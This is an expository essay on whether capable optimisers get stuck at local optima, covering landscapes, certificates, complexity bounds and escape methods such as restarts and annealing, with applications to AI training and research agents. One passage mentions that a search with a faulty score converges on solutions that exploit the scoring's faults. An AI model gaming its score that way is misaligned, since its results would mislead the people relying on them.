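# Can a capable optimiser get stuck at a local optimum, and what would that mean for advanced AI?

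## What it means to be stuck

Optimisation is the search for a solution that scores as well as possible on some measure. The solution might be the shortest delivery route, or the neural network weights that give the fewest wrong predictions. Many methods start with one solution, try small changes to it and keep the ones that help. They stop when they reach a local optimum, which is a solution that no small change improves. A much better solution may still exist further away.

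Artificial intelligence depends on methods of this kind. Training adjusts a model's weights step by step, and finished models now run their own searches, revising a program or a proof to raise its score. This gives an old question from optimisation theory a new form: can a very capable optimiser still end up at a local optimum, or would it detect this and leave? The answer depends largely on what "stuck" means, because people use the word for several different situations.

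### A landscape with two peaks

An optimiser tries to raise a quantity called its objective. Plotting the objective as height over the space of all possible solutions gives a landscape, with good solutions on the hills and bad ones in the valleys. When the aim is to lower the quantity, as in training a neural network, it is usually called a loss, and the good solutions are in the valleys instead.

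A very small landscape is enough to cause trouble. This one is a line of thirteen positions:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 2 |

A hill climber is a program that compares its current position with those it can reach in one move, goes to the highest, and stops when none is higher. Suppose each move is one position to the left or right. Starting at position 0, the climber moves to position 1 and then to position 2, which has height 5. It stops there because the positions on either side have heights of 3 and 4. It never checks position 10, where there is a peak of height 9.

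The neighbourhood of a solution x, written N(x), is the set of solutions an optimiser can reach from x in a single move. When the optimiser is maximising an objective f, a solution x\* is a global optimum if f(x\*) ≥ f(x) for every solution x, and a local optimum if this holds for every x in N(x\*). *A Tutorial on Variable Neighborhood Search* (Hansen and Mladenović, 2003) gives both definitions for minimisation. Every global optimum is also a local optimum, so an optimiser is stuck at a local optimum only when that optimum is not global.

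The basin of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which a given optimiser ends there. For the climber described above, positions 0 to 5 form the basin of the lower peak and positions 6 to 12 that of the higher one. A different optimiser can have different basins on the same landscape. Position 6, at the bottom of the valley, has higher ground on both sides. The climber described above compares the two sides and goes right, but one that looks left first and takes any improvement would end at height 5. *Nearest-Better Network for Visualizing and Analyzing Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) also defines the basin relative to the optimiser, as the set of solutions from which a particular local search arrives at the optimum.

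If the climber can instead move up to seven positions at a time, it can go from position 2 to position 9, at height 7, and from there to the peak at position 10. Position 2 is then no longer a local optimum, although the heights have not changed. With moves of at most six positions it would still be one, because the furthest position within reach, position 8, has a height of only 4. Hansen and Mladenović state the general rule that a local optimum for one neighbourhood need not be one for another, while a global optimum is a local optimum for every neighbourhood.

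Whether an optimiser is at a local optimum therefore depends on what moves it can make. The picture of hills makes this easy to forget. Jones, in *One Operator, One Landscape*, complains that researchers in evolutionary computation often leave "landscape" undefined because everyone grasps the image immediately and so nobody asks the obvious questions. He proposes a separate landscape for each kind of move. Formal treatments such as *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (2008) also make the neighbourhood part of the landscape's definition. But using "landscape" for the heights alone is handier, because we can then say that the landscape stayed the same while the optimiser gained new moves.

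An optimiser can be stuck even when a better solution is nearby. *Local search algorithms* (Lathrop, 2018), a set of course slides, describes a ridge that runs at an angle to every available step. For example, a climber on a square grid might be able to move only north, south, east or west while standing on a narrow ridge that rises towards the north-east. Every available step then leads down off the side, although a diagonal step would lead up.

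Allowing longer moves can leave an optimiser with fewer places to get stuck, but it also means more neighbours to check. If one move can lead anywhere, every local optimum is global, but checking the neighbourhood means checking the whole space. Suppose solutions are strings of 100 binary digits. If a move flips one digit, each solution has 100 neighbours. There are 4,950 ways to flip exactly two digits and 161,700 ways to flip exactly three, and the whole space holds about 10^30 strings. Hansen and Mladenović warn that a method whose moves change three or more components may take longer than an exact algorithm on small and medium problems. Whether a capable optimiser gets stuck therefore depends partly on which moves it has and how many it can examine.

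### Stopping places that are not peaks

An optimiser can also stop on a plateau, a region where moves change the objective little or not at all. If positions 4 to 8 all had a height of 3, a climber at position 6 would find the same height on both sides and have no direction to follow. It would be at a local optimum by the definition above, because nothing in its neighbourhood is better. Yet two level steps either way would bring it to a point next to higher ground, which *NILS* (2012) calls a portal. The portal at position 4 leads to the lower peak and the one at position 8 to the higher. Some authors require a local optimum to be strictly better than all its neighbours, which excludes position 6, but the climber would still stop there.

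In a continuous landscape, an optimiser can get stuck on ground that is only nearly flat. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of minimising tanh(x) from a start at x = 4, where the slope is about 0.0013. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, takes steps in proportion to the slope, so it barely moves for a long time, even though decreasing x would still lower the function.

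A saddle point is a point where the slope is zero but some direction still leads to improvement. For example, the loss x² − y² has a saddle point at (0, 0), where it rises in both directions along the x axis and falls in both directions along the y axis. An optimiser that uses only the slope has no direction to follow at exactly that point. One that also measures curvature can distinguish a saddle, which curves upward in some directions and downward in others, from a local minimum, which curves upward in every direction. A saddle is much easier to escape than a true local optimum because there are better solutions arbitrarily close to it.

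### Three conditions that go by one name

The climber at position 2 may be stuck in the sense that it cannot tell that anything better exists. It knows only its own height of 5 and the heights of 3 and 4 on either side, and these would be the same if 5 were the highest point on the line. Lathrop's slides compare hill climbing to searching for the top of Everest in thick fog with amnesia. The fog hides everything beyond the neighbourhood, and the amnesia prevents comparison with places already visited. A climber at the top, position 10, is just as ignorant, because the heights it knows, 9, 7 and 6, do not show that the search is over. Hansen and Mladenović distinguish exact algorithms, which return an optimal solution and a proof that it is optimal, from heuristics, which may return the same solution without a proof. Such a proof is much harder to obtain for some problems than for others.

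Suppose next that someone tells the climber that a height of 9 exists somewhere on the line. The climber is still at position 2, and it may not know where the higher peak is. Or it may know the exact position but be unable to get there, because unit steps lead down through heights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and its rule forbids descent. In either case, the optimiser can tell that something better exists but cannot find or reach it. AI agents that do machine-learning research can get stuck in the same way. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into a search policy, which chooses the candidate to work on next, and operators, which turn that candidate into new ones. Fixed operators limit what the agent can produce, however well the policy chooses. For instance, a single standard instruction to debug a program cannot carry out the repeated diagnosis that a complex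 error requires.

In a third condition, the optimiser could reach the better solution but does not count it as better. Suppose the climber can make long moves, but its height gauge reads no higher than 5, so positions 9, 10 and 11 all read 5. The climber can examine every one of them, but it finds no improvement on its present reading and stays where it is. It is stuck if judged by real height, since it is four units below the best position, but by its own gauge it has reached a global optimum.

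The same textbook chapter shows a milder version that occurs in ordinary machine learning, where training lowers the error on a limited set of examples but the designers care about error on new data. In the chapter's illustration, the training error is lowest near x = 1.0 and the error on new data is lowest near x = 1.1. An optimiser could cross that small distance at once, but it has no reason to because the training error is higher on the other side. More search power does not help and can do harm. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that without a trustworthy score, even a perfect search algorithm would converge on solutions that exploit faults in the scoring. Knowing the score's limits is not enough either, because an optimiser built to raise the reading on its gauge might know that the gauge stops at 5 and still have no reason to move.

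An optimiser's score may rise for a while and then go flat because the optimiser lacks information, because it has no route to a better solution, or because it has already satisfied its objective. An observer who sees only the score cannot tell which of these is the cause.

### Where an AI system can be stuck

An AI system can be stuck in four places, and a halt in one of them does not imply a halt in the others.

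During training, the solution is the network's full set of weights. Gradient descent can stop or slow greatly where the loss has little or no slope.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The solution is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action. OpenAI's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization*, which describes one such training algorithm, warns that the policy usually becomes less random as it exploits rewards already found, and that this may trap it in a local optimum.

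When a model is used as an agent, the solution is whatever the agent is working on, such as a program, a proof or an experimental design. The agent can keep refining one approach when a different one would work better.

Finally, if AI systems come to build their own successors, the solution being optimised is the design of the whole line of systems. That line is stuck if no system in it can produce a better one.

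The neighbourhood is harder to define for a language model than for the climber. Yang and Cao (2026) point out in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* that older search methods relied on a hand-designed move generator, whereas in automated research a language model now proposes the next candidate based on the task and the search history. Such a model can in principle write any text, so formally every solution is one move away. In practice, some proposals are so improbable that they might as well be out of reach, so being at a local optimum is a matter of degree for these systems. If each attempt independently has a chance p of finding an improvement, the search needs 1/p attempts on average. That is only ten attempts if p is one in ten, but a billion if p is one in a billion, which exceeds most budgets.

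### What "capable" can mean

The word "capable" needs the same care, because an optimiser can be better than another in more than one way.

A more capable optimiser may simply have more computation, which lets it examine a larger neighbourhood, start again from more places, or continue for longer. On the line of thirteen positions, an optimiser that can check all thirteen will find the best one. But a computer checking a billion strings a second would need about 40 trillion years to check every string of 100 binary digits.

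A capable optimiser may have a better model of the landscape and so waste fewer moves. A climber at position 2 that has reason to believe peaks on this line lie eight positions apart would try one jump of eight and land on the higher peak, without examining the positions between. This knowledge usually comes from the problem itself. *Variable Landscape Search* (2024) says that choosing a good neighbourhood structure requires a deep understanding of the problem and prior knowledge of its features. Even a general-purpose method includes some model of the landscape because, as Yang and Cao observe, each way of organising a search relies on assumptions about it. If those assumptions are wrong, the optimiser jumps to the wrong places.

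Or it may be able to reformulate the problem by describing the same solutions in different terms, so that different ones become neighbours. For example, the thirteen positions can be written as four-digit binary numbers, with each move flipping one digit, provided the result is still on the line. Position 2 is 0010 and position 10 is 1010, so the higher peak at position 10, which was eight unit steps from position 2, is now one move away. But single flips also create new local optima at positions 4 and 9, which a climber taking unit steps leaves without difficulty. A climber that could use both kinds of move would stop only at position 10.

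Reformulation can also help when the landscape is continuous. One example is the problem of fitting a given number of equal discs inside a circle without overlap and making them as large as possible. The centre of each disc can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates, or by its distance and angle from the middle of the circle. *Reformulation Descent Applied to Circle Packing Problems* (2003) is based on the observation that a search can stop at a point in one description but not at the same point in the other. However, if both descriptions keep similar arrangements close together, a true local optimum in one is also a local optimum in the other, so switching frees only a search that stopped somewhere else, such as at a saddle point.

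Someone or something still has to find the helpful description. *Formulation Space Search for Circle Packing Problems* (Mladenović, Plastria and Urošević, 2007) treats this as a search problem too. Each disc's centre can be given in either coordinate system, so n discs allow 2^n mixed descriptions, and the method moves among these as well as among arrangements of discs. A search over descriptions also has neighbourhoods, and it can get stuck too.

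## Whether an optimiser can tell that something better exists

The climber at position 2 cannot tell from the heights around it whether the line has a higher peak. Some optimisers can, because they know a fact about the whole landscape. Mathematicians have worked out in some detail how much such facts help and what an optimiser can learn without them.

### Proofs that nothing is better

Convexity is the simplest such fact. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Suppose an optimiser is minimising a convex function f and is at x, but a better point y exists. At a fraction t of the way from x to y, f is at most (1 − t)f(x) + t f(y), which is less than f(x). Since t can be as small as we like, there are better points arbitrarily close to x, so x is not a local minimum. Every local minimum of a convex function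 is therefore global, and an optimiser that knows its problem is convex can tell whether a better point exists by examining only its immediate surroundings.

Most problems are not convex, but an optimiser may still obtain a certificate, which is a checkable proof that no solution is better than a stated value. For example, a workshop might make stools and benches. A stool takes 6 hours and 1 plank and earns 5, while a bench takes 4 hours and 2 planks and earns 4. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 planks, and it can sell only whole items. If each move adds or removes one item, the problem has four local optima: 3 benches (earning 12), 2 stools and 2 benches (18), 3 stools and 1 bench (19), and 4 stools (20).

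Suppose the optimiser has found the plan with 4 stools. To see how much any plan could earn, it can price each hour at 0.75 and each plank at 0.50. A stool then uses resources worth 6 × 0.75 + 0.50 = 5 and a bench uses 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.50 = 4, which is exactly what each earns. The workshop's whole stock is worth 24 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.50 = 21, so no plan can earn more than 21. This limit is called a dual bound because finding the best prices is a second problem paired with that of finding the best plan.

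A plan that earns 21 might still exist. Branch and bound can check this by splitting the plans into groups and finding an upper bound on what each group can earn. A plan with b benches leaves 6 − 2b planks, enough for 6 − 2b stools, so it earns at most 5(6 − 2b) + 4b = 30 − 6b. With two or more benches, that is at most 18. With one bench, 20 hours remain, enough for three stools and a total of 19. With no benches, 24 hours are enough for four stools and a total of 20. The present plan is therefore optimal. On larger problems, the method saves work by discarding a whole group once its bound is no better than the best plan found, although the number of groups can still grow exponentially.

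An upper bound can rule out better plans, but it can't prove that one exists. If the optimiser had the plan that earns 18, the bound of 21 might be higher than any plan can earn. Proving that a better plan exists usually requires finding one.

For some problems, an optimiser can limit how far its solution is from the best one, even if it can't tell whether a better one exists. Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues discuss an example in *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020). This is the max-cut problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A convex approximation to the problem gives an upper bound, and rounding its solution at random gives a division that achieves, on average, at least about 0.878 of the maximum. An optimiser can thus come within about 12 per cent of the best division without knowing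 whether it has found it. Convex problems allow more precision. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues explain in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) that, for a broad class of methods, the calculations that improve the solution can also supply a bound, which lets the optimiser compute the most its value could differ from the best.

### What queries alone can establish

In the black-box model, an optimiser can only submit a solution and receive its score, perhaps with the slope at that point. An example is a system that tunes a chemical process by running it.

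Any finite number of queries leaves gaps, and if nothing limits how fast the function can change, a peak of any height could fit into one of them. Baritompa and Stephens (1996) showed in *Global optimization requires global information* that a deterministic method must sample a dense set to find the optimal value, meaning its queries must come arbitrarily close to every point in the space. Adding randomness does not remove this limitation, since for some functions the probability of success is arbitrarily small.

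Knowing how steep the function can be helps. A function of d variables, each between 0 and 1, has Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the largest difference in any one variable. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, gives a short proof that guaranteeing an accuracy of e on such functions takes about (L/2e)^d evaluations.

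The proof uses an opponent who chooses the function during the search. Dividing each side of the cube into p equal parts gives p^d small boxes. The opponent answers every query by saying that the value at that point is 0. If the optimiser makes fewer than p^d queries, at least one box contains no queried point. The opponent can then place a peak in that box, with its top at the centre, falling to 0 at the edges. The centre is 1/(2p) from the edges, so the peak can be L/(2p) high without being too steep. This function is 0 at every queried point, so all the opponent's replies were true, but the optimiser has missed the peak.

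With L = 1, e = 0.05 and d = 10, p is 10 and there are 10^10 boxes. No method can guarantee an error below 0.05 with fewer than 10^10 evaluations. At a million evaluations a second, 10^10 evaluations take just under three hours, but in 20 dimensions the number rises to 10^20 and the time to about three million years. Evaluating the function once at the centre of each box guarantees an error of at most 0.05, because every point is within 0.05 of a centre. Nesterov concludes that no method does better than this uniform grid in the worst case.

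Knowing the slope does not help against this opponent, because the function is flat at every point the optimiser has queried. Danilova and colleagues state the bound for methods that use derivatives as well as values. Choosing queries at random helps little. A method that makes five billion queries can visit at most half of the 10^10 boxes, so some particular box has at least a one-half chance of being missed, and the peak could be there. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) uses the same construction, in which two functions differ only inside one unsampled box, so queries outside that box cannot distinguish them.

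A smoother landscape takes less computation to search. *Constrained, Global Optimization of Functions with Lipschitz Continuous Gradients* (2020) gives a bound for the case where there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. The worst-case computation then grows in proportion to (1/e)^(d/2) instead of (1/e)^d, where e is the allowed error and d is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, making the answer a hundred times more accurate multiplies the computation by 10^10 instead of 10^20. This growth is still exponential in the number of dimensions. Finding the exact optimum can be impossible even on a line, where approximate answers take little computation. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) proves that for some functions of limited steepness, no algorithm can guarantee any positive chance of finding the exact minimum in finite time.

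Convex functions take far fewer evaluations to optimise. The best methods that Gasnikov and colleagues describe for them need on the order of d ln(LD/e) evaluations, where D is the diameter of the region and each evaluation also returns a slope. On the ten-dimensional cube, with L and e as before, that is about 40, multiplied by a constant factor.

The black-box bounds apply only to optimisers that have no other information. Gasnikov and colleagues describe how interior-point methods outperformed methods that mathematicians had proved to be the best possible. The proof covered only methods that treat the function as a black box, whereas interior-point methods use the problem's internal structure. An AI system that can read the program that computes its score is also outside the black-box model.

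### Averaging over every landscape

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, concerns averages instead of worst cases. Let X be a finite set of solutions and Y a finite set of scores. An algorithm chooses each new solution on the basis of the solutions and scores so far, and it never evaluates the same solution twice. Write d_m for the sequence of scores it obtains in m evaluations. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

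Σ_f P(d_m | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d_m | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all functions f from X to Y. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores obtained therefore has the same average for every algorithm. When the aim is to find a high point, an algorithm that always climbs does no better on average than one that always descends.

The thirteen positions show why. There are 9^13, or about 2.5 trillion, ways to give each position a whole-number height from 1 to 9. The climber that started at position 0 has seen heights of 2, 3, 5 and 4 at positions 0 to 3. Among the landscapes that match those four heights, each height from 1 to 9 occurs equally often at every position from 4 to 12. If every landscape were equally likely, each of those positions would have four chances in nine of being higher than 5, so it would make no difference where the climber looked next. The climber could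 still be almost certain that a higher position exists, because the chance that none of the nine unvisited positions exceeds 5 is (5/9)^9, or about 0.5 per cent.

The usual reply is that real problems are not a uniform sample from all possible functions. In nearly all of those functions, the heights of neighbouring positions are unrelated. But a small change to a delivery route usually makes a small change to its length, and a method that assumes this does better than chance. Wolpert and Macready themselves show that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of problems, which is why many search methods work well in practice.

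The reply is sound, so the theorem does not show that a capable optimiser can do no better than random search on real problems. The theorem also leaves out computing time and methods such as branch and bound, which use the scores of partial solutions. But an optimiser still cannot infer anything about places it has not visited from scores alone, without some assumption that links the two. Wolpert and Macready stress in a later paper that beating random search requires knowledge of the specific problem. They also point out in the 1997 paper that, without further assumptions, an algorithm's behaviour so far on a function gives no grounds for predicting its later behaviour on that function. A thousand steps without improvement are therefore evidence of a global optimum only if we know something about how such landscapes usually behave.

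### When the formula is known

An optimiser that has the formula for its objective need not depend on queries, but working out where the formula is lowest may take too long. Nesterov gives an example based on a puzzle: can a set of n stones with whole-number weights a₁, …, aₙ be divided into two piles of equal weight? Let xᵢ be 1 if stone i goes in the first pile and −1 if it goes in the second. The piles balance when Σaᵢxᵢ = 0. Now consider the function

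f(x) = Σxᵢ⁴ − (1/n)(Σxᵢ²)² + (Σaᵢxᵢ)⁴ + (1 − x₁)⁴.

f is never negative. The first two terms cancel only if all the xᵢ have the same size, the third is zero only if the weighted sum is zero, and the last is zero only if x₁ = 1. So f can reach 0 exactly when an equal division exists. For weights of 3, 5, 6 and 8, it reaches 0 at (1, −1, −1, 1), because 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. Even with the whole formula and the lower bound of 0, an optimiser at a local minimum above 0 must solve the puzzle to find out whether f can reach 0.

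The stones problem is NP-hard, and so is minimising functions like f. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a method can solve. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that such a method can check, and for the stones the proof is the division itself. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do. If they are right, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method.

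Checking whether a point is a local minimum can be as hard as checking whether it is a global one, even though a local minimum depends only on the point's immediate surroundings. Suppose an optimiser is minimising xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix and no variable may be negative, and it is at the origin, where the value is 0. Halving every variable divides xᵀQx by four without changing its sign. So if the value is negative at any permitted point, repeated halving gives points arbitrarily close to the origin where it is also negative. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when xᵀQx is at least 0 at every permitted point, which is also the condition for a global minimum. A matrix Q that meets this condition is called copositive.

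For example, x² + y² + z² − 1.2(xy + yz + zx) is 0 when all three variables are 0. It rises if only one or two of them increase, but falls if all three increase equally, reaching −0.6 at (1, 1, 1). With n variables, there are 2^n − 1 combinations that could increase together, and no known shortcut works for every matrix. Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that testing for copositivity is NP-hard, as Ahmadi and Zhang recount in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (2020).

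Checking for a local minimum is just as hard without constraints. Replacing each variable with the square of a new one turns the problem into checking whether the origin is a local minimum of a fourth-degree polynomial whose variables can take any sign. Curvature distinguishes an ordinary saddle point from a minimum, but it does not help here because the slope and curvature are both zero at the origin.

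Even so, an optimiser might avoid the hard cases by finding another local minimum that is easy to verify. In 1992 Pardalos and Vavasis listed as an open problem how hard it is to find any local minimiser of a quadratic function over a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides). Ahmadi and Zhang proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this in general, or even guarantee a point within a distance of c^n from a local minimiser, where n is the number of variables and c is any constant.

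Their proof uses another puzzle, which is to decide whether a network contains r nodes with no links between them. They construct a quadratic function from the network and r, on a region where no variable is negative and the sum of the variables has an upper limit. The only local minimiser is the origin if no such group of nodes exists, but if one does, every local minimiser lies on the far side of the region. Knowing even roughly where a local minimiser is would therefore solve the puzzle. With two nodes and r = 2, the function is ½(x + y)² if the nodes are linked, which is lowest at the origin. If they are not linked, it is ½x² + ½y² − 2xy, which keeps falling as x and y grow together until they reach the limit. The slope at the origin is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the nodes are linked.

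Cubic polynomials without constraints are much easier. In *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* (2020), Ahmadi and Zhang show how to check in polynomial time whether a point is a local minimum of a cubic, and how to find a local minimum by solving semidefinite programs, a kind of convex problem with efficient solution methods. This is partly because a cubic has at most one local minimum along any straight line, unless it is constant there. But deciding whether a cubic has any point of zero slope is NP-hard, even though every local minimum is such a point.

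An optimiser minimising a cubic polynomial can also be certain that something better exists. A cubic with a nonzero third-degree term falls without limit in some direction, so none of its local minima is global. For instance, x³ − 3x has a local minimum of −2 at x = 1, but its value at x = −3 is −18.

Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization*, sets out the easy and hard cases by degree. The pattern is the same for checking a given point and for deciding whether a local minimum exists:

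| Degree of the objective | No constraints | Linear constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| 3 | Polynomial time to check; semidefinite programs to find | NP-hard |
| 4 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### How far NP-hardness reaches

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of a problem. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method solves every case correctly, but one may still solve most of the cases that matter. The stones problem is easy when the weights are small, for example with a hundred stones that each weigh less than a thousand units, because a method that Nesterov mentions takes time roughly proportional to the total weight. Ahmadi and Zhang argue that any fast heuristic for finding local minimisers must fail on a significant portion of cases, but these need not resemble problems that arise in practice. Research on the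 overlap gap property, among other work, provides evidence about typical random problems, and experiments are needed to find out how hard the landscapes of neural networks are.

NP-hardness also does not rule out a good approximate answer, as max-cut shows. A small problem may be manageable even if the time needed grows exponentially with problem size.

Within those limits, the result applies to every program on a conventional computer, however intelligent. A more capable optimiser might recognise helpful structure in its particular problem, or guess well where a weaker one would search blindly. It still could not be both fast and correct on every case of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP.

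An optimiser could find the global optimum of a large problem and still be unable to prove that it is optimal in a way that anyone could check in a reasonable time. Suppose it always guessed the best division of the stones at once. If the piles balanced, anyone could check the result. If they did not, the optimiser would need to show that no other division balances, and nobody knows a form of proof for this that is always short. Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a short proof. If such a form of proof existed, every "no" answer would have one too, which most computer scientists doubt.

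### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Without a certificate, an optimiser can still estimate how likely it is to have missed something better. One common approach, multistart, runs a local search from many random starting points. On the line of thirteen positions, six lead to the lower peak, so the chance that five random starts all end there is (6/13)^5, or about 2 per cent.

Suppose a better optimum has a basin that fills a share q of the space. The chance that n independent, uniformly random starts all miss it is (1 − q)^n. If the basin fills 1 per cent of the space, the chance that 300 starts all miss it is about 5 per cent. Given unlimited time, uniform random sampling will come arbitrarily close to the optimal value of a continuous function with probability 1, but it gives no indication of when it is close enough, so the optimiser needs a rule for when to stop.

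A Bayesian stopping rule also uses the number of different optima found so far. Before the search, it treats every number of optima as equally likely, and likewise every division of the space among their basins. If n searches have found w different optima, and n is well above w, the expected share of the space in undiscovered basins is w(w + 1)/(n(n − 1)). After 100 searches that found 5 optima, this is 30/9,900, or about 0.3 per cent. The optimiser can stop when this share falls below a threshold, or when the expected gain from another search is too small to justify the effort.

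These estimates measure the size of undiscovered basins, not the height of the peaks in them. The hidden peak in the ten-dimensional cube occupies one part in 10^10 of the volume, so a million random starts would miss it 99.99 per cent of the time. The Bayesian rule would then correctly estimate that undiscovered basins made up almost none of the volume. But this is a reason to stop only if good solutions tend to have large basins, which has to be established separately for each kind of problem.

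The starting points must also be independent and spread evenly over the whole space. A language model that proposes them, as in the automated research Yang and Cao describe, favours the kinds of solution its training made probable. If a hundred searches from such starting points all end at the same solution, this may be because the starting points were too similar, in which case the formula would greatly underestimate what remains undiscovered.

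## How an optimiser leaves a local optimum, and when it cannot

An optimiser can look for a better solution without first proving that one exists. It can start again elsewhere, accept worse solutions for a while, make longer moves or describe the problem differently. How well each method works depends on the landscape.

### Starting again

The simplest way out is to abandon the current solution and climb again from a random starting point. As with multistart, the probability that n starts all miss the global optimum's basin is (1 − p)^n, where p is the basin's share of the space. A 99 per cent chance of hitting the basin therefore requires ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) starts, rounded up. That is 459 starts for p = 0.01, and six on the line of thirteen positions, where seven lead to the higher peak. When p is small, the number is close to 4.6/p, so a basin a tenth the size requires about ten times as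 many starts.

Basins can shrink very fast as a problem grows. Suppose a solution has twenty positions, each on its own copy of the line, and the objective is the sum of the twenty heights. A climb reaches the global optimum only if all twenty positions start in the right basin. The chance of that is (7/13)^20, or about 4 in a million, so the optimiser needs about 1.1 million climbs for 99 per cent confidence. With a hundred positions, it would need more than 10^27.

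An optimiser that notices that the lines do not affect one another can search each line separately. Ten starts on each of the twenty lines, or 200 short climbs, give the same confidence as the 1.1 million restarts. Restarting all twenty lines together is wasteful here because a typical climb ends with about eleven of them at their higher peak, and the restart discards those along with the rest.

### Accepting worse solutions

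Simulated annealing can leave a local optimum because it sometimes moves downhill. At each step it proposes a random neighbour of the current solution. It accepts any improvement, and it accepts a loss of height D with probability exp(−D/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. At a high temperature it accepts almost any move, while at a low one it behaves much like an ordinary hill climber.

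To leave the lower peak on the line, the climber must descend from height 5 to height 1 in four steps of one unit each. The chance that it accepts four losses in a row is exp(−1/T)^4, or exp(−4/T), where T is the temperature. The total loss of 4 is the barrier, and the typical waiting time grows in proportion to exp(barrier/T). At a temperature of 0.4, exp(4/0.4) is about 22,000. Halving the temperature to 0.2 raises the exponential to about 485 million.

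The barrier in the other direction, from height 9 down to height 1, is 8. At a temperature of 0.4, the climber takes on the order of 22,000 steps to leave the lower peak and on the order of 485 million to leave the higher one. So in the long run it spends nearly all its time around the higher peak. Lowering the temperature widens this difference but also lengthens both waits, which is why annealing starts at a high temperature and cools gradually.

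Bruce Hajek worked out in 1988 how slow the cooling has to be. Define the depth of a local optimum as the smallest loss that an optimiser must accept on the way from there to something better, and let d be the greatest depth of any local optimum that is not global. Suppose there are finitely many solutions, moves can connect any two of them and every move is reversible. If the temperature T_k at step k falls steadily towards zero, the chance of being at a global optimum tends to 1 exactly when the sum

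Σ exp(−d/T_k)

over all steps is infinite. With the schedule T_k = c/ln(k + 1), each term equals (k + 1)^(−d/c), and the sum is infinite exactly when c is at least d.

On the line, d is 4, so the fastest schedule of this form that keeps the guarantee is 4/ln(k + 1). It takes about 22,000 steps to cool to a temperature of 0.4 and about 485 million to reach 0.2, whereas checking every solution would take thirteen evaluations. On large problems, too, keeping the guarantee can take more steps than checking every solution. Most users therefore cool much faster and give up the guarantee.

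### Making larger moves

An optimiser can also jump over a valley. Basin hopping makes a random jump from a local optimum, climbs from wherever it lands, and compares the new peak with the old one. From position 2, a jump of four is enough, because a climber that lands at position 6 then climbs the higher peak. A single move without that climb would need to cover seven positions. In effect, each position now has the height of the peak it leads to, so positions 0 to 5 have height 5 and the rest have height 9. This removes the valley, but requires a full climb after every jump.

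After a very short jump, the climber usually returns to the same peak, and a very long jump is no better than a restart. Variable neighbourhood search, which Hansen and Mladenović describe in their tutorial, starts with short jumps, lengthens them when they fail, and goes back to short ones after a success.

Short jumps work well when the optimiser can improve a solution in parts. In the problem with twenty lines, suppose each jump moves one randomly chosen line to a random position, and the optimiser keeps the result unless it is worse. From a typical local optimum, with eleven lines already at their higher peak, the optimiser needs on average about 105 jumps to reach the global optimum, compared with about 240,000 climbs by restarting.

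An optimiser fails to leave a local optimum when an improvement requires many changes at once and none of them helps alone. Suppose the nearest better string of 100 binary digits differs from the current one in ten places. There are about 17 trillion strings at that distance, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs about five hours to try them all. If the better string differs in twenty places, the same computer needs about 17,000 years.

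### Leaving a saddle point

Saddle points are much less of an obstacle. On the earlier loss x² − y², which has a saddle point at (0, 0), gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 multiplies y by 1.1 at each step. If y is exactly 0, it stays there, but if random noise moves it to one millionth, it grows to 1 in about 145 steps. Growing from a millionth of a millionth takes only twice as many steps.

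The same thing happens near any strict saddle point, one where the loss curves downward in at least one direction. When there are many variables, only a small part of the noise points downhill, but repeated multiplication soon makes up for this. In a million dimensions that part is typically about a thousandth of the whole, which would add only about 72 steps to the example. Rong Ge and colleagues proved in 2015 that, for smooth functions whose saddle points are all strict, noisy gradient descent gets close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps. In 2017 Simon Du and colleagues showed that without noise, gradient descent can take exponentially long to pass a series of saddle points, even from an ordinary random start.

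The argument depends on curvature, and the loss x² − y⁴ has none in the y direction at the origin, although it also falls as y moves away from 0. Gradient descent with the same step size, starting at y = 0.001, takes about 2.5 million steps to escape. The polynomials used to prove that checking for a local minimum is NP-hard also have flat points of this kind. Even when every saddle point is strict, the theorem guarantees only a local minimum, which may not be a good one.

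### When good solutions are far apart

For some random problems, mathematicians have proved that large classes of algorithm cannot get near the optimum. Many of these proofs rely on the overlap gap property. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) explains it with the example of a club with n members, any two of whom know each other with probability one half. The task is to find the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else.

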